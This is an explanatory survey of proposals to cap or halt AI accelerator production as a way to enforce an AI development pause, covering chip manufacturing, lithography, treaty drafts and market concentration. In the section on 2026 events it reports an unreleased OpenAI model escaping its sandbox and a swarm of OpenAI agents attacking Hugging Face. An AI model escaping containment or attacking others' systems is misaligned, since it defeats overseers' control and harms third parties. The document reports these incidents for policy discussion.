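# Limiting Chip Production to Enforce a Pause in AI Development

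## How AI chips are made, and what limiting them would mean

Limiting chip production is a proposed way to enforce an AI pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown by one or more developers or states in the development of more capable AI systems. Developers train and run these systems on AI accelerators, which are chip packages for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Very few firms can make the parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors and joins them to memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If the few governments with authority over these five firms agreed to stop or cap production, the supply of new accelerators would shrink for almost every developer in the world, whether or not its own government had joined the agreement. The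 main exception would be developers supplied by China's own chipmakers.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs a model. Limits can target compute because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and plug in, while anyone who has data or an algorithm can copy it and pass it on. Leading developers also need a great many chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (August 2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the number for one cutting-edge model at more than 100,000, running for months, though Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute.

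### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, illustrates how AI accelerators are made. Newer chips have different parts but go through the same steps.

Nvidia designs the processor but owns no fab, the factory where chips are made. Its engineers lay out 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and the wires between them. A specialist uses the design files to prepare the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Other firms prepare the silicon by purifying quartz, melting it, forming it into cylinders and slicing those into thin wafers, as Kwang and Lee describe in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

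TSMC is a foundry, a firm whose fabs make chips that other companies design. It builds the processor on the wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the mask's pattern onto the film (lithography), washes part of the film away, and then etches or fills the places left bare. An advanced processor has dozens of layers, and a wafer spends months in the fab.

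The processor needs memory that can keep up with it, because AI calculations move enormous quantities of numbers in and out of memory. An ordinary memory chip across the circuit board would be too slow and leave the processor idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and running wires vertically through the silicon, which fits many more connections into a small area. The H100 has five such stacks.

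Advanced packaging joins the processor to the HBM, a step required to make a working accelerator. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with much denser wiring than a circuit board.

The remaining steps are closer to ordinary electronics manufacturing. Contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards, typically eight H100s to a server, and add conventional processors, networking and cooling. Data-centre operators install the servers in racks. An H100 costs about $30,000, so a site with hundreds of thousands of accelerators costs billions of dollars. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the power use of such a site to that of a small city.

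How quickly a production limit took effect would depend on which step it stopped. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it already owns, and the effect would appear later, when chipmakers could not add capacity. If TSMC stopped starting new wafers for AI processors, accelerators would keep arriving for some months while it finished the wafers already in the fab. Stopping packaging would take effect soonest, but it would leave finished processors and memory stacks in warehouses, available to anyone who could package them.

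### Why EUV matters, and what DUV can do instead

Smaller transistors let a designer fit more computing into the same area and run it on less power. How small they can get depends largely on the light in the lithography machine. A textbook formula gives the finest pattern that a single exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

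The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light of 193 nanometres. It is called "immersion" DUV because a thin layer of purified water sits between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres. The wavelength is fourteen times shorter, but the finest line is only three and a half times finer because EUV optics gather a narrower cone of light.

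Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV lithography machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to If Anyone Builds It.

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below the 36-nanometre limit by splitting one dense pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, or by adding etching and coating steps that multiply the lines. Each pass has to line up almost perfectly with the last. Kwang and Lee quote the analyst Samirul Ariff Othman as saying that this creates more chances for misalignment and defects and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

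Small losses at each exposure compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten layers of a processor need one EUV exposure each, or four DUV exposures each, and that every exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips. About 90 per cent would survive the ten EUV exposures, but only 67 per cent would survive the forty DUV exposures. Real fabs differ a good deal, but the example shows why DUV can produce advanced chips and still be a poor way to make them in quantity. The Chinese foundry SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines, used DUV to make the Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor for Huawei in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged its performance to be about that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

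### Three ways to enforce a pause through hardware

Governments can use chips to enforce a pause by limiting production, restricting who may buy them, or monitoring what their owners do with them. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips suit this kind of control: large clusters are detectable, suppliers can exclude particular users, computing power is easy to quantify, and few firms control the supply. The three approaches rely on these properties to different degrees.

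A production cap limits how many AI accelerators or key components firms may make in a period, possibly to zero. It depends mainly on there being few suppliers. It would restrict all of those suppliers' customers, an American developer as much as a Gulf state's sovereign fund. Sastry and colleagues list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the possible uses of compute policy, but only as an illustration, and they say they disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

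The United States already restricts who can buy chips. It put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019 and widened its restrictions to China's whole chip industry in 2022. These controls limit where accelerators can be sold but don't necessarily reduce how many are made, since chips barred from China can be sold in the United States instead. They therefore appeal to people who want to slow down without losing a lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants both a slower pace and restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that go to China.

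Monitoring use is the only one of these approaches that covers AI chips already in service, which a production cap would not affect. Governments could keep a registry of chips, require developers to report large training runs, or make such runs depend on the consent of several parties. According to If Anyone Builds It, checks on existing chips would probably require inspectors inside data centres, and remote checks could suffice only for new chips with the right security features. Every country with a large data centre would therefore have to admit inspectors, whereas a production cap needs the agreement of only the few countries that host the suppliers.

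### Annual output and installed stock

An example with invented numbers illustrates this last point. Suppose the world makes 1 million accelerators in year 1, 2 million in year 2 and 4 million in year 3. At the end of year 3, the installed stock, meaning all the accelerators made so far and still in use, is 7 million. The table shows the stock over the next three years under different assumptions.

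| Installed stock at year's end, in millions | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps doubling | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| Cap at 4 million a year | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Production stops | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Production stops, and a fifth of the stock drops out each year | 7 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

If chip output were capped at its current level, the stock of accelerators would still grow to nearly three times its size in three years. A complete stop would end that growth, but developers could go on training with the 7 million accelerators they already have. Because output had been doubling, the effect of a stop would increase quickly. After one year, the stock would be a little under half of what it would otherwise have been, and after three years it would be a ninth.

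The bottom row is the least certain. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI accelerators depreciate quickly and that more efficient generations replace them. But a chip that loses its market value to a newer model still works, and if nobody made newer models, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. The stock might well shrink more slowly under a production stop than it does today.

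Counting chips also leaves out improvements in hardware and algorithms. Each new generation of chips is faster than the last, so stopping production would forgo more computing power than the table suggests. But algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, would let developers do more each year with the same 7 million chips.

### The demand for a slowdown in 2026

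In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies began to ask for a slowdown. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September Amodei called for slower gains in capability, citing AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him. That same month OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training,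 urges AI guardrails*, 2026), and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The US government has declined to impose a slowdown. President Trump said in September that he did not want to lose the American lead to China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026), and in November he warned that refusing approvals for data centres would send AI builders abroad (NDTV Profit, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*, 2026). On 3 December his officials met the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. They set dates for external auditors and internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but none of the milestones the White House announced limits the pace of training.

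Neither chief executive has asked for fewer chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. He wants a slowdown, which is an AI pause in the broad sense but much milder than a halt. His first step is a 14-day wait before Anthropic applies a new frontier model to research on making its successors more capable. He does accept, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, that a law could limit the compute that companies use to raise capabilities, though he would rather tie the rules to the capabilities themselves.

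All of these measures govern how a developer uses the chips it has, and they depend on rivals doing the same. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI complains of often making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A production limit, by contrast, would affect all developers who buy from the same suppliers, including those who never agreed to slow down.

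Whether limiting chip production could enforce a pause depends on how much it would slow AI development and for how long. The many accelerators already in use would reduce its effect, and the governments that host the suppliers would have to consent. The limits would also become less effective if other firms learned to make the same chips, or if better algorithms made new chips matter less.

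## The published proposals to stop or cap chip output

Proposals to limit chip production range from an annual quota to scrapping the factories. They differ in which stage of production they would restrict, who would give the order, and what would happen to chips already in use. Some, but not all, depend on China's agreement, and few include much detail about how the limit would end.

### Restricting fabs to slow Moore's law

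The idea of limiting chip production is older than today's AI industry. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, set it out in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay whose figures date mostly from the early 2010s. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double roughly every two years. Branwen examined whether a government could slow this trend to delay brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, which some people consider an existential risk. He cites estimates that emulation would take between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ operations per second. If it needs anything close to that much computing power, it can't arrive until chips improve.

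He targets chip factories, known as fabs. He compares the industry to a bow tie, with many skills and materials entering on one side, many products leaving on the other, and a few factories forming the knot. When he wrote, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty manufacturers could make chips of the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make the 20- and 22-nanometre chips, then the most advanced. Rising costs were pushing firms out of chipmaking. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, while TSMC expected to spend $26 billion on one it planned to start in 2015.

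Branwen argues that economies of scale in chipmaking are too strong for regulation to scatter the industry into smaller fabs that are harder to control. Chips from small fabs would be much more expensive, so scattering the industry would itself slow progress.

A government could target chip research or existing fabs. If research stopped, existing fabs would become slightly more efficient and then level off. Without fabs, research could continue, but people could use the results only to make chips by hand in tiny, expensive batches. Branwen imagines a body with worldwide authority, such as the UN Security Council, giving the order and using means that range from withdrawing research subsidies to military force.

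Branwen doesn't argue that anyone should do this. More expensive chips would hurt poor countries, and slower economic growth leads to deaths, so he thinks the case would have to be very solid and says he can't make it. He also expected a hardware slowdown to favour AI that programmers build from scratch, because it might depend more on clever software than on computing power. Today's proposals aim to slow this kind of AI by limiting hardware, because the most capable AI has needed enormous amounts of compute. His reasoning would apply again if algorithms came to matter much more than chips.

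### An annual quota

Sastry and colleagues describe a more specific measure, a regulation limiting how much AI compute chipmakers may produce each year. It would cap the compute available for AI and slow its growth, which might give safety research time to catch up. A government could try this without a multilateral agreement, but Sastry and colleagues warn that developers elsewhere might not slow down too.

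Limiting compute is stricter than limiting the number of chips. Suppose a government held output at 4 million accelerators a year and each year's chips were 30 per cent faster than the last. After three years, the annual output would supply about 2.2 times as much computing power. Under a limit on compute, manufacturers would have to make fewer chips as each one got faster, and regulators would need an agreed way to measure performance.

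Sastry and colleagues call the quota crude and doubt it, partly because it would raise the price of compute and hurt the buyers who already struggle to afford it. It would also probably turn chipmakers into lasting opponents, since cutting output would more likely cost them money than raise their profits. A quota can in theory raise producers' profits, as a cartel does by holding back supply, but there are so few makers of AI chips that they can already charge high prices.

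A quota would also discourage firms from building fabs. If the government later lifted the quota, output might not rise for several years, because a new fab takes years to build and costs billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues consider this a drawback, but someone who wants a long pause might see it as an advantage, since the next government couldn't quickly undo the slowdown.

Perhaps the most serious problem with a quota is that the chips would go to the highest bidders. The richest developers are also closest to the frontier, and they could outbid universities and smaller companies. Their supply might keep growing for some time even if total output were fixed, so a quota could slow them less than the cap on total output would suggest.

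As an alternative, Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at market price, then resell them or rent out their computing power at whatever pace seemed safe. For example, the reserve might review AI progress every six months and, if AI was moving too fast, release half of the chips that buyers had ordered and keep the other half until the next review. Chipmakers would still get paid, so they would have a reason to build fabs. The reserve could also refuse buyers it hadn't vetted, and it could earn back some of its costs by letting people use the stored chips for graphics or less risky AI projects.

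The reserve would be expensive, and its chips would lose value as newer ones came out. It would slow AI without reversing it. Its operators would control the pace of an entire technical field, a power societies rarely give to policymakers. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether giving them that power would ever be wise.

### Licences and a Chip Producers Alliance

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) works out a quota in more detail. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop any training run above a set amount of compute. Production limits are one of the system's eleven mechanisms.

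Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip, using measures such as memory bandwidth or results on standard performance tests. Each chipmaking country or bloc would then divide a production quota among its manufacturers. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples. These governments would coordinate their quotas through an international agreement or a new Chip Producers Alliance, and could adjust them as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

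The quotas would be enforced through licensing. A manufacturer would need approval to produce more than a set amount, and national regulators would check its reports against what its factories had made. A firm that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could pay fines, lose its licence or lose access to lithography tools and design software. Governments could also reward firms for limiting production. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less.

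They base the quotas on two very different models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration decides each year how much of each controlled substance manufacturers may make, according to its estimate of legitimate need. A similar quota for AI chips would require an estimate of legitimate demand, which is harder to make than it is for painkillers because the same accelerator can be used to answer customers' questions one month and to train a more capable model the next.

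OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, has no authority above its members, who agree among themselves how much to pump. A Chip Producers Alliance would be closer to this arrangement and would share its weakness, which is that each member can earn more by exceeding its quota while the others keep to theirs. Oil producers at least gain from higher prices when they limit output, but if Sastry and colleagues are right about profits, chipmakers would not gain from a limit, and their governments would have to enforce the quota for safety alone.

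Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global regime, but their list of producers omits China. Unless China joined, the alliance's quota would not cover Chinese-made accelerators. The alliance would also have less to threaten Chinese firms with, because the United States and its allies already restrict those firms' access to advanced chipmaking tools.

Other parts of the scheme would cover chips already in use, and the pause depends more on these controls than on the quota. One of them, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, would let a chip do only a certain amount of computation before its owner had to ask an authority for a new licence. They think manufacturers could add this to existing chips within about a year by updating the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

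### Production under watch, with a ban in reserve

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (individual calculations), a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They would also restrict research into better AI algorithms.

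Article VI of the draft lets chip production continue by default. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every new AI chip, from fabrication of the processor and the HBM through testing, packaging and assembly to the chip's arrival at a declared data centre. Any plant the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body was satisfied with the arrangements there.

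The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues intend this limit to allow for replacing old chips and for modest expansion. They want to stop any country from building up enough capacity for what they call breakout, which means leaving the agreement and racing to superintelligence before anyone could intervene. The agreement would slow AI mainly through its limits on training and research.

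The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. The technical body would normally approve and track sales of AI chips between members. Sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would first consider how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or quit the agreement. The presumption would be against selling either to countries outside the coalition.

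Scher and colleagues explain the difference by how long each purchase matters. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that bought many and then left the agreement would have an ageing stock. A country that had used its membership to build a chip industry could keep making new chips for many years after leaving.

Scher and colleagues treat a complete ban on new AI chips as the fallback if the coalition could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. They accept that a ban would leave fewer chips that could be diverted, but they prefer monitored production because it would preserve the uses of new chips outside AI development, such as running existing models for more people. A ban would also need monitoring, since somebody would have to check that the fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

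Members would have 120 days to find every existing cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and still use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues argue that new production will not soon make the old chips irrelevant, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

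China's consent is essential to this plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. Taiwan, whose status complicates any treaty with China, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

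The agreement has no fixed end and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also mention strong protection against misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions are more specific than those in most other proposals, but governments would still have to agree on when they had been met.

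### Calls in 2026 for a complete halt

In early 2026 some people also began to advocate a moratorium on hardware alone, which would completely halt the production and sale of new AI accelerators for the data centres that train models. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV equipment and agreements covering the fabs.

The advocates of a moratorium start their argument with open models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimate that these models are three to fifteen months behind the best closed ones. They argue that however careful the leading companies are, someone else will soon have similar capabilities and can remove the safeguards. They also doubt that anyone can verify limits on software or on how owners use their chips. They would rather control production, because they think a fab is much harder to hide than a data centre.

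Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding data centres. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, though smaller ones would be harder to find. This disagreement largely explains why they would let chip production continue and track where the chips go, while the other side would stop production.

The moratorium would leave existing chips in service, so current uses of AI could continue, but developers would not get the hardware for their next generation of models. Its advocates admit that it would cost trillions of dollars and also harm scientific computing, weather forecasting and medical imaging. Limiting it to chips for training would be difficult because manufacturers can't tell which accelerators will train models and which will run them. The moratorium would therefore probably have to cover nearly all data-centre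 accelerators.

Advocates of the moratorium expect China to have a reason to agree, because a freeze on both sides would keep it from falling further behind in chipmaking. They are less sure how the moratorium should end, but they propose letting computing power grow again in steps, to address the worry that developers would save up years of better algorithms and apply them all at once when new chips became available.

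Another 2026 proposal went further and called for dismantling the whole compute supply chain. Governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Possible targets include TSMC's fabs, ASML, the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, and the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, that supply high-purity quartz to the chip industry. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back chips from their owners, perhaps well above the market price.

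The case for such a drastic step is partly about civil liberties. As AI becomes cheaper to build, a government worried about it may feel driven to monitor everyone's computer use. Removing the hardware would reduce the need for this surveillance, although the authorities might still have to monitor people who had worked in the industry. The plan relies on an international commitment, and an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to persuade other countries to join. The plan is meant to last, and would include programmes to stop anyone from developing more powerful AI hardware again.

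Supporters think consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in a decade. How much they would lose depends on how much governments shut down. The fabs that make AI processors use much the same equipment to make phone chips, and pure quartz is useful for all kinds of chips. A plan that stopped only AI accelerator production would be far less disruptive than one that closed TSMC, but it would also leave machines and skilled workers in place for a restart.

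Scher and colleagues consider a similar option, in which governments would decommission both the existing chips and the supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose a milder plan to preserve the benefits of today's AI and because they hope monitoring will be enough.

No member of the US Congress has introduced a bill like either proposal. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would restrict data centres and chip exports, but not chip production.

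### Withholding lithography machines

All of these halts would need several governments to act together. An earlier blog post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, argues that the EU could impose a halt alone, without agreement from the US or China. ASML and Zeiss are both based in EU countries, so the EU could block exports of EUV machines and their optics.

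How quickly production then fell would depend on how long chipmakers could keep their existing machines running without ASML's parts and engineers. The post's author admits to not knowing how much maintenance the machines need. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says EUV machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded. ASML could use these to stop the machines at once.

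The post describes a power the EU has but doesn't include a plan for using it, rules for existing chips, or conditions for resuming exports. Which European authority could lawfully order a stop to exports is a separate question.

### A substitute for agreement, or a way to enforce one

In the EU example, a chokepoint substitutes for broad agreement because whoever controls the machines can slow everyone else down without their consent. Sastry and colleagues' quota could also work this way if the government imposing it had authority over enough of the world's production.

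PauseAI would use the same chokepoints for a different purpose, to enforce a pause that states have already accepted. It doesn't expect any country to pause on its own, because that country would suffer the economic and strategic disadvantages while the whole world shared the gain in safety. It therefore wants an international agreement first. Governments would then press companies such as ASML and TSMC to make sure that nobody used their products for a dangerous training run.

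Most of the other proposals depend on international agreement. Scher and colleagues begin with a deal between the United States and China. The calls for a moratorium and for dismantling the supply chain would restrict hardware more, but their supporters also want China to take part. Branwen's regulator would need authority over the whole world. The Chip Producers Alliance is an intermediate case because a handful of producing countries could restrict everyone's supply of chips, although Al Ramiah and colleagues want it to be part of a global system.

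A chokepoint used in place of an international agreement can miss China's own chipmakers. If the EU withheld EUV machines, TSMC would eventually suffer, but SMIC would keep producing with DUV, and the restriction would weaken as SMIC and other producers outside its reach improved. Under the MIRI draft agreement, inspectors would monitor SMIC just as they monitored TSMC. A chokepoint that enforces such an agreement can cover these other producers too, but it does nothing until their governments sign.

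Supporters of both approaches often compare chips to nuclear weapons, which have spread to far fewer countries than people once feared. Critics reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them an obvious interest in enforcing it, whereas a limit on chips would require the leading producers to give up their advantage. But breaking a chip limit to overtake the frontier would be harder than building a first atomic bomb, because a country would have to surpass the world's best chips without the foreign suppliers that every current producer depends on.

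The table compares the proposals on these points.

| Proposal | Stage it targets | Who gives the order | Existing chips | Must China agree? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen: slowing Moore's law | Fabs, or research into better chips | A world body such as the UN Security Council | Not the target, which is future progress | In effect, because the rules would be global | The delay matters only until brain emulation or AI built from scratch arrives |
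| Sastry and colleagues: annual quota | Output of AI compute | A government or group of governments | Stay in use | No, but slowing down alone may not work | Regulators lift the quota; output may take years to recover |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: licences and quotas | Manufacture of high-performance AI chips | National regulators, coordinated by an alliance or treaty | Other mechanisms limit their use | Not for the alliance as they sketch it, though the wider regime is global | Governments adjust the quotas as conditions change |
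| Scher and colleagues: monitored production, with a ban as fallback | HBM and processor fabrication through to assembly, plus equipment sales | A coalition led by the United States and China | Move into declared facilities under monitoring | Yes | Governments judge that superintelligence can be developed safely |
| Hardware moratorium (2026) | New accelerators for data centres, through fabs and EUV exports | Governments with control over the supply chain, then an international agreement | Stay in use | Its advocates seek China's agreement | Computing power grows again in steps, on conditions still to be settled |
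| Dismantling the supply chain (2026) | Fabs, lithography and possibly raw materials | Governments under an international commitment | Governments buy them back and remove them | Its supporters look to a US–China agreement | Meant to last |
| *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* | Exports of EUV machines and optics | The EU | Stay in use | No | No conditions given |

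## What market data show about how few producers there are

The proposals to cap chip output all assume that only a few firms can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two. But they concluded that governments could halt the production of new AI chips as a last resort, because the world has only a handful of suitable fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. They considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. They also assessed the stages of production together, although a limit on lithography machines would work very differently from a limit on memory.

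### Who supplies each stage

ASML sells all of the world's EUV machines. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML buys all its optics from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to a reading of ASML's annual report on longform.social. If Zeiss stopped delivering, ASML could finish only the machines for which it already had mirrors.

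Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, can mass-produce the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), according to Soha's *TSMC, Samsung, Intel 'đặt cược' tương lai vào một cỗ máy*. TSMC makes almost all of these chips, though. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, so it doesn't include production that Samsung, Intel or TSMC's plants outside Taiwan have added since.

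Akimitsu's market-share figures for the next stages are for 2025 and come mostly from market-research firms and analysts. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the HBM, and the largest of the three has about 57 per cent of the market. TSMC does 90 per cent of advanced packaging. One designer, clearly Nvidia though Akimitsu doesn't name it, supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators.

TSMC's share of advanced packaging depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu equates advanced packaging with CoWoS, which is TSMC's own method, so that definition favours a high share for TSMC. PauseAI uses a looser definition and names ASE as probably the largest company in packaging and interconnects for AI chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield. Other kinds of packaging are little help to an accelerator maker if they can't join HBM to a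 large processor.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four firms of equal size score 4 × 25², or 2,500. In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90 per cent share contributes 8,100. The other 10 per cent would add only 100 if a single competitor held it, and 10 if ten firms held 1 per cent each. Akimitsu adds nothing for small firms that a data source lumps together, so packaging scores 8,100, slightly below the true figure.

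Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. The table gives Akimitsu's scores, plus scores for accelerators and optics calculated from the shares above.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
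|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| HBM | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan as a whole) | no figure for firms | – |
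| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |
| EUV optics | 100% (Zeiss) | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that the markets for AI models and cloud computing are much less concentrated than the markets for the hardware behind them. This is the basic attraction of a production limit. A government that regulated developers directly would have to deal with about a dozen model providers, each with less than a fifth of usage, while a limit on packaging would have to bind mainly one firm. Akimitsu measures usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so the usage shares are only a proxy.

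### Why a high score may not mean control

The index rises with the dominance of the largest firms, but someone enforcing a production limit cares more about coverage, the share of the world's supply that would stop if certain firms obeyed. HBM scores about half as high as packaging, yet orders to three firms would cover all HBM production. An order to TSMC alone would miss a tenth of advanced packaging, and whoever supplied that tenth would have a strong reason to expand.

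Akimitsu's score can also be used to work out how the three HBM makers divide the market. The leader's 57 per cent share contributes 3,249 of the 4,174 points. The other two makers share 43 per cent of the market and contribute the remaining 925 points, so they must have about 22 and 21 per cent. If the leader is SK Hynix, as PauseAI says, then SK Hynix and Samsung together make almost four-fifths of the world's HBM. South Korea could stop that production alone, but a complete halt would also require action by the United States, where Micron is based.

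Nvidia's position gives much less control over chip production than one might expect from its 86 per cent share. If a government ordered Nvidia to stop selling accelerators, TSMC and the memory makers could offer their spare capacity to Google, AMD and other designers. Output would drop while customers adapted their software and designers placed larger orders, but it would then recover. Akimitsu similarly warns that a firm with a high share may be unable to raise prices if competitors can enter easily or its buyers are powerful.

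ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but DUV machines can also produce advanced chips. China can't buy EUV machines but still accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Halting only EUV shipments wouldn't affect those sales.

Market shares describe a year's sales, so they leave out the accelerators already in service. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts these at 20.2 million frontier chips in a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Market shares also don't show how quickly a small producer could grow if the large ones stopped, or whether any government would be willing to order a halt.

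### Limiting quantities instead of raising prices

A government with authority over a chokepoint might prefer to tax the product instead of capping it. Akimitsu's analysis suggests that this would do little where the product is a small part of an accelerator's cost. For small changes, the rule is:

percentage rise in the product's cost = input's share of the cost × percentage rise in the input's price

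Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is an extreme case. If it made up 0.1 per cent of an accelerator's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1 per cent to that cost. But a manufacturer that needs gallium and can't get any can't make the chip. HBM probably accounts for much more of the cost, so a tax on it would have more effect, but buyers prepared to spend billions of dollars on a data centre might still pay.

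China also holds a chokepoint, since it produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. That gives the gallium market a score of 9,804, almost as high as the score for EUV machines. If America and its allies imposed a limit that China opposed, they would depend on China for a material that their own chipmakers need.

### How many other products a limit would affect

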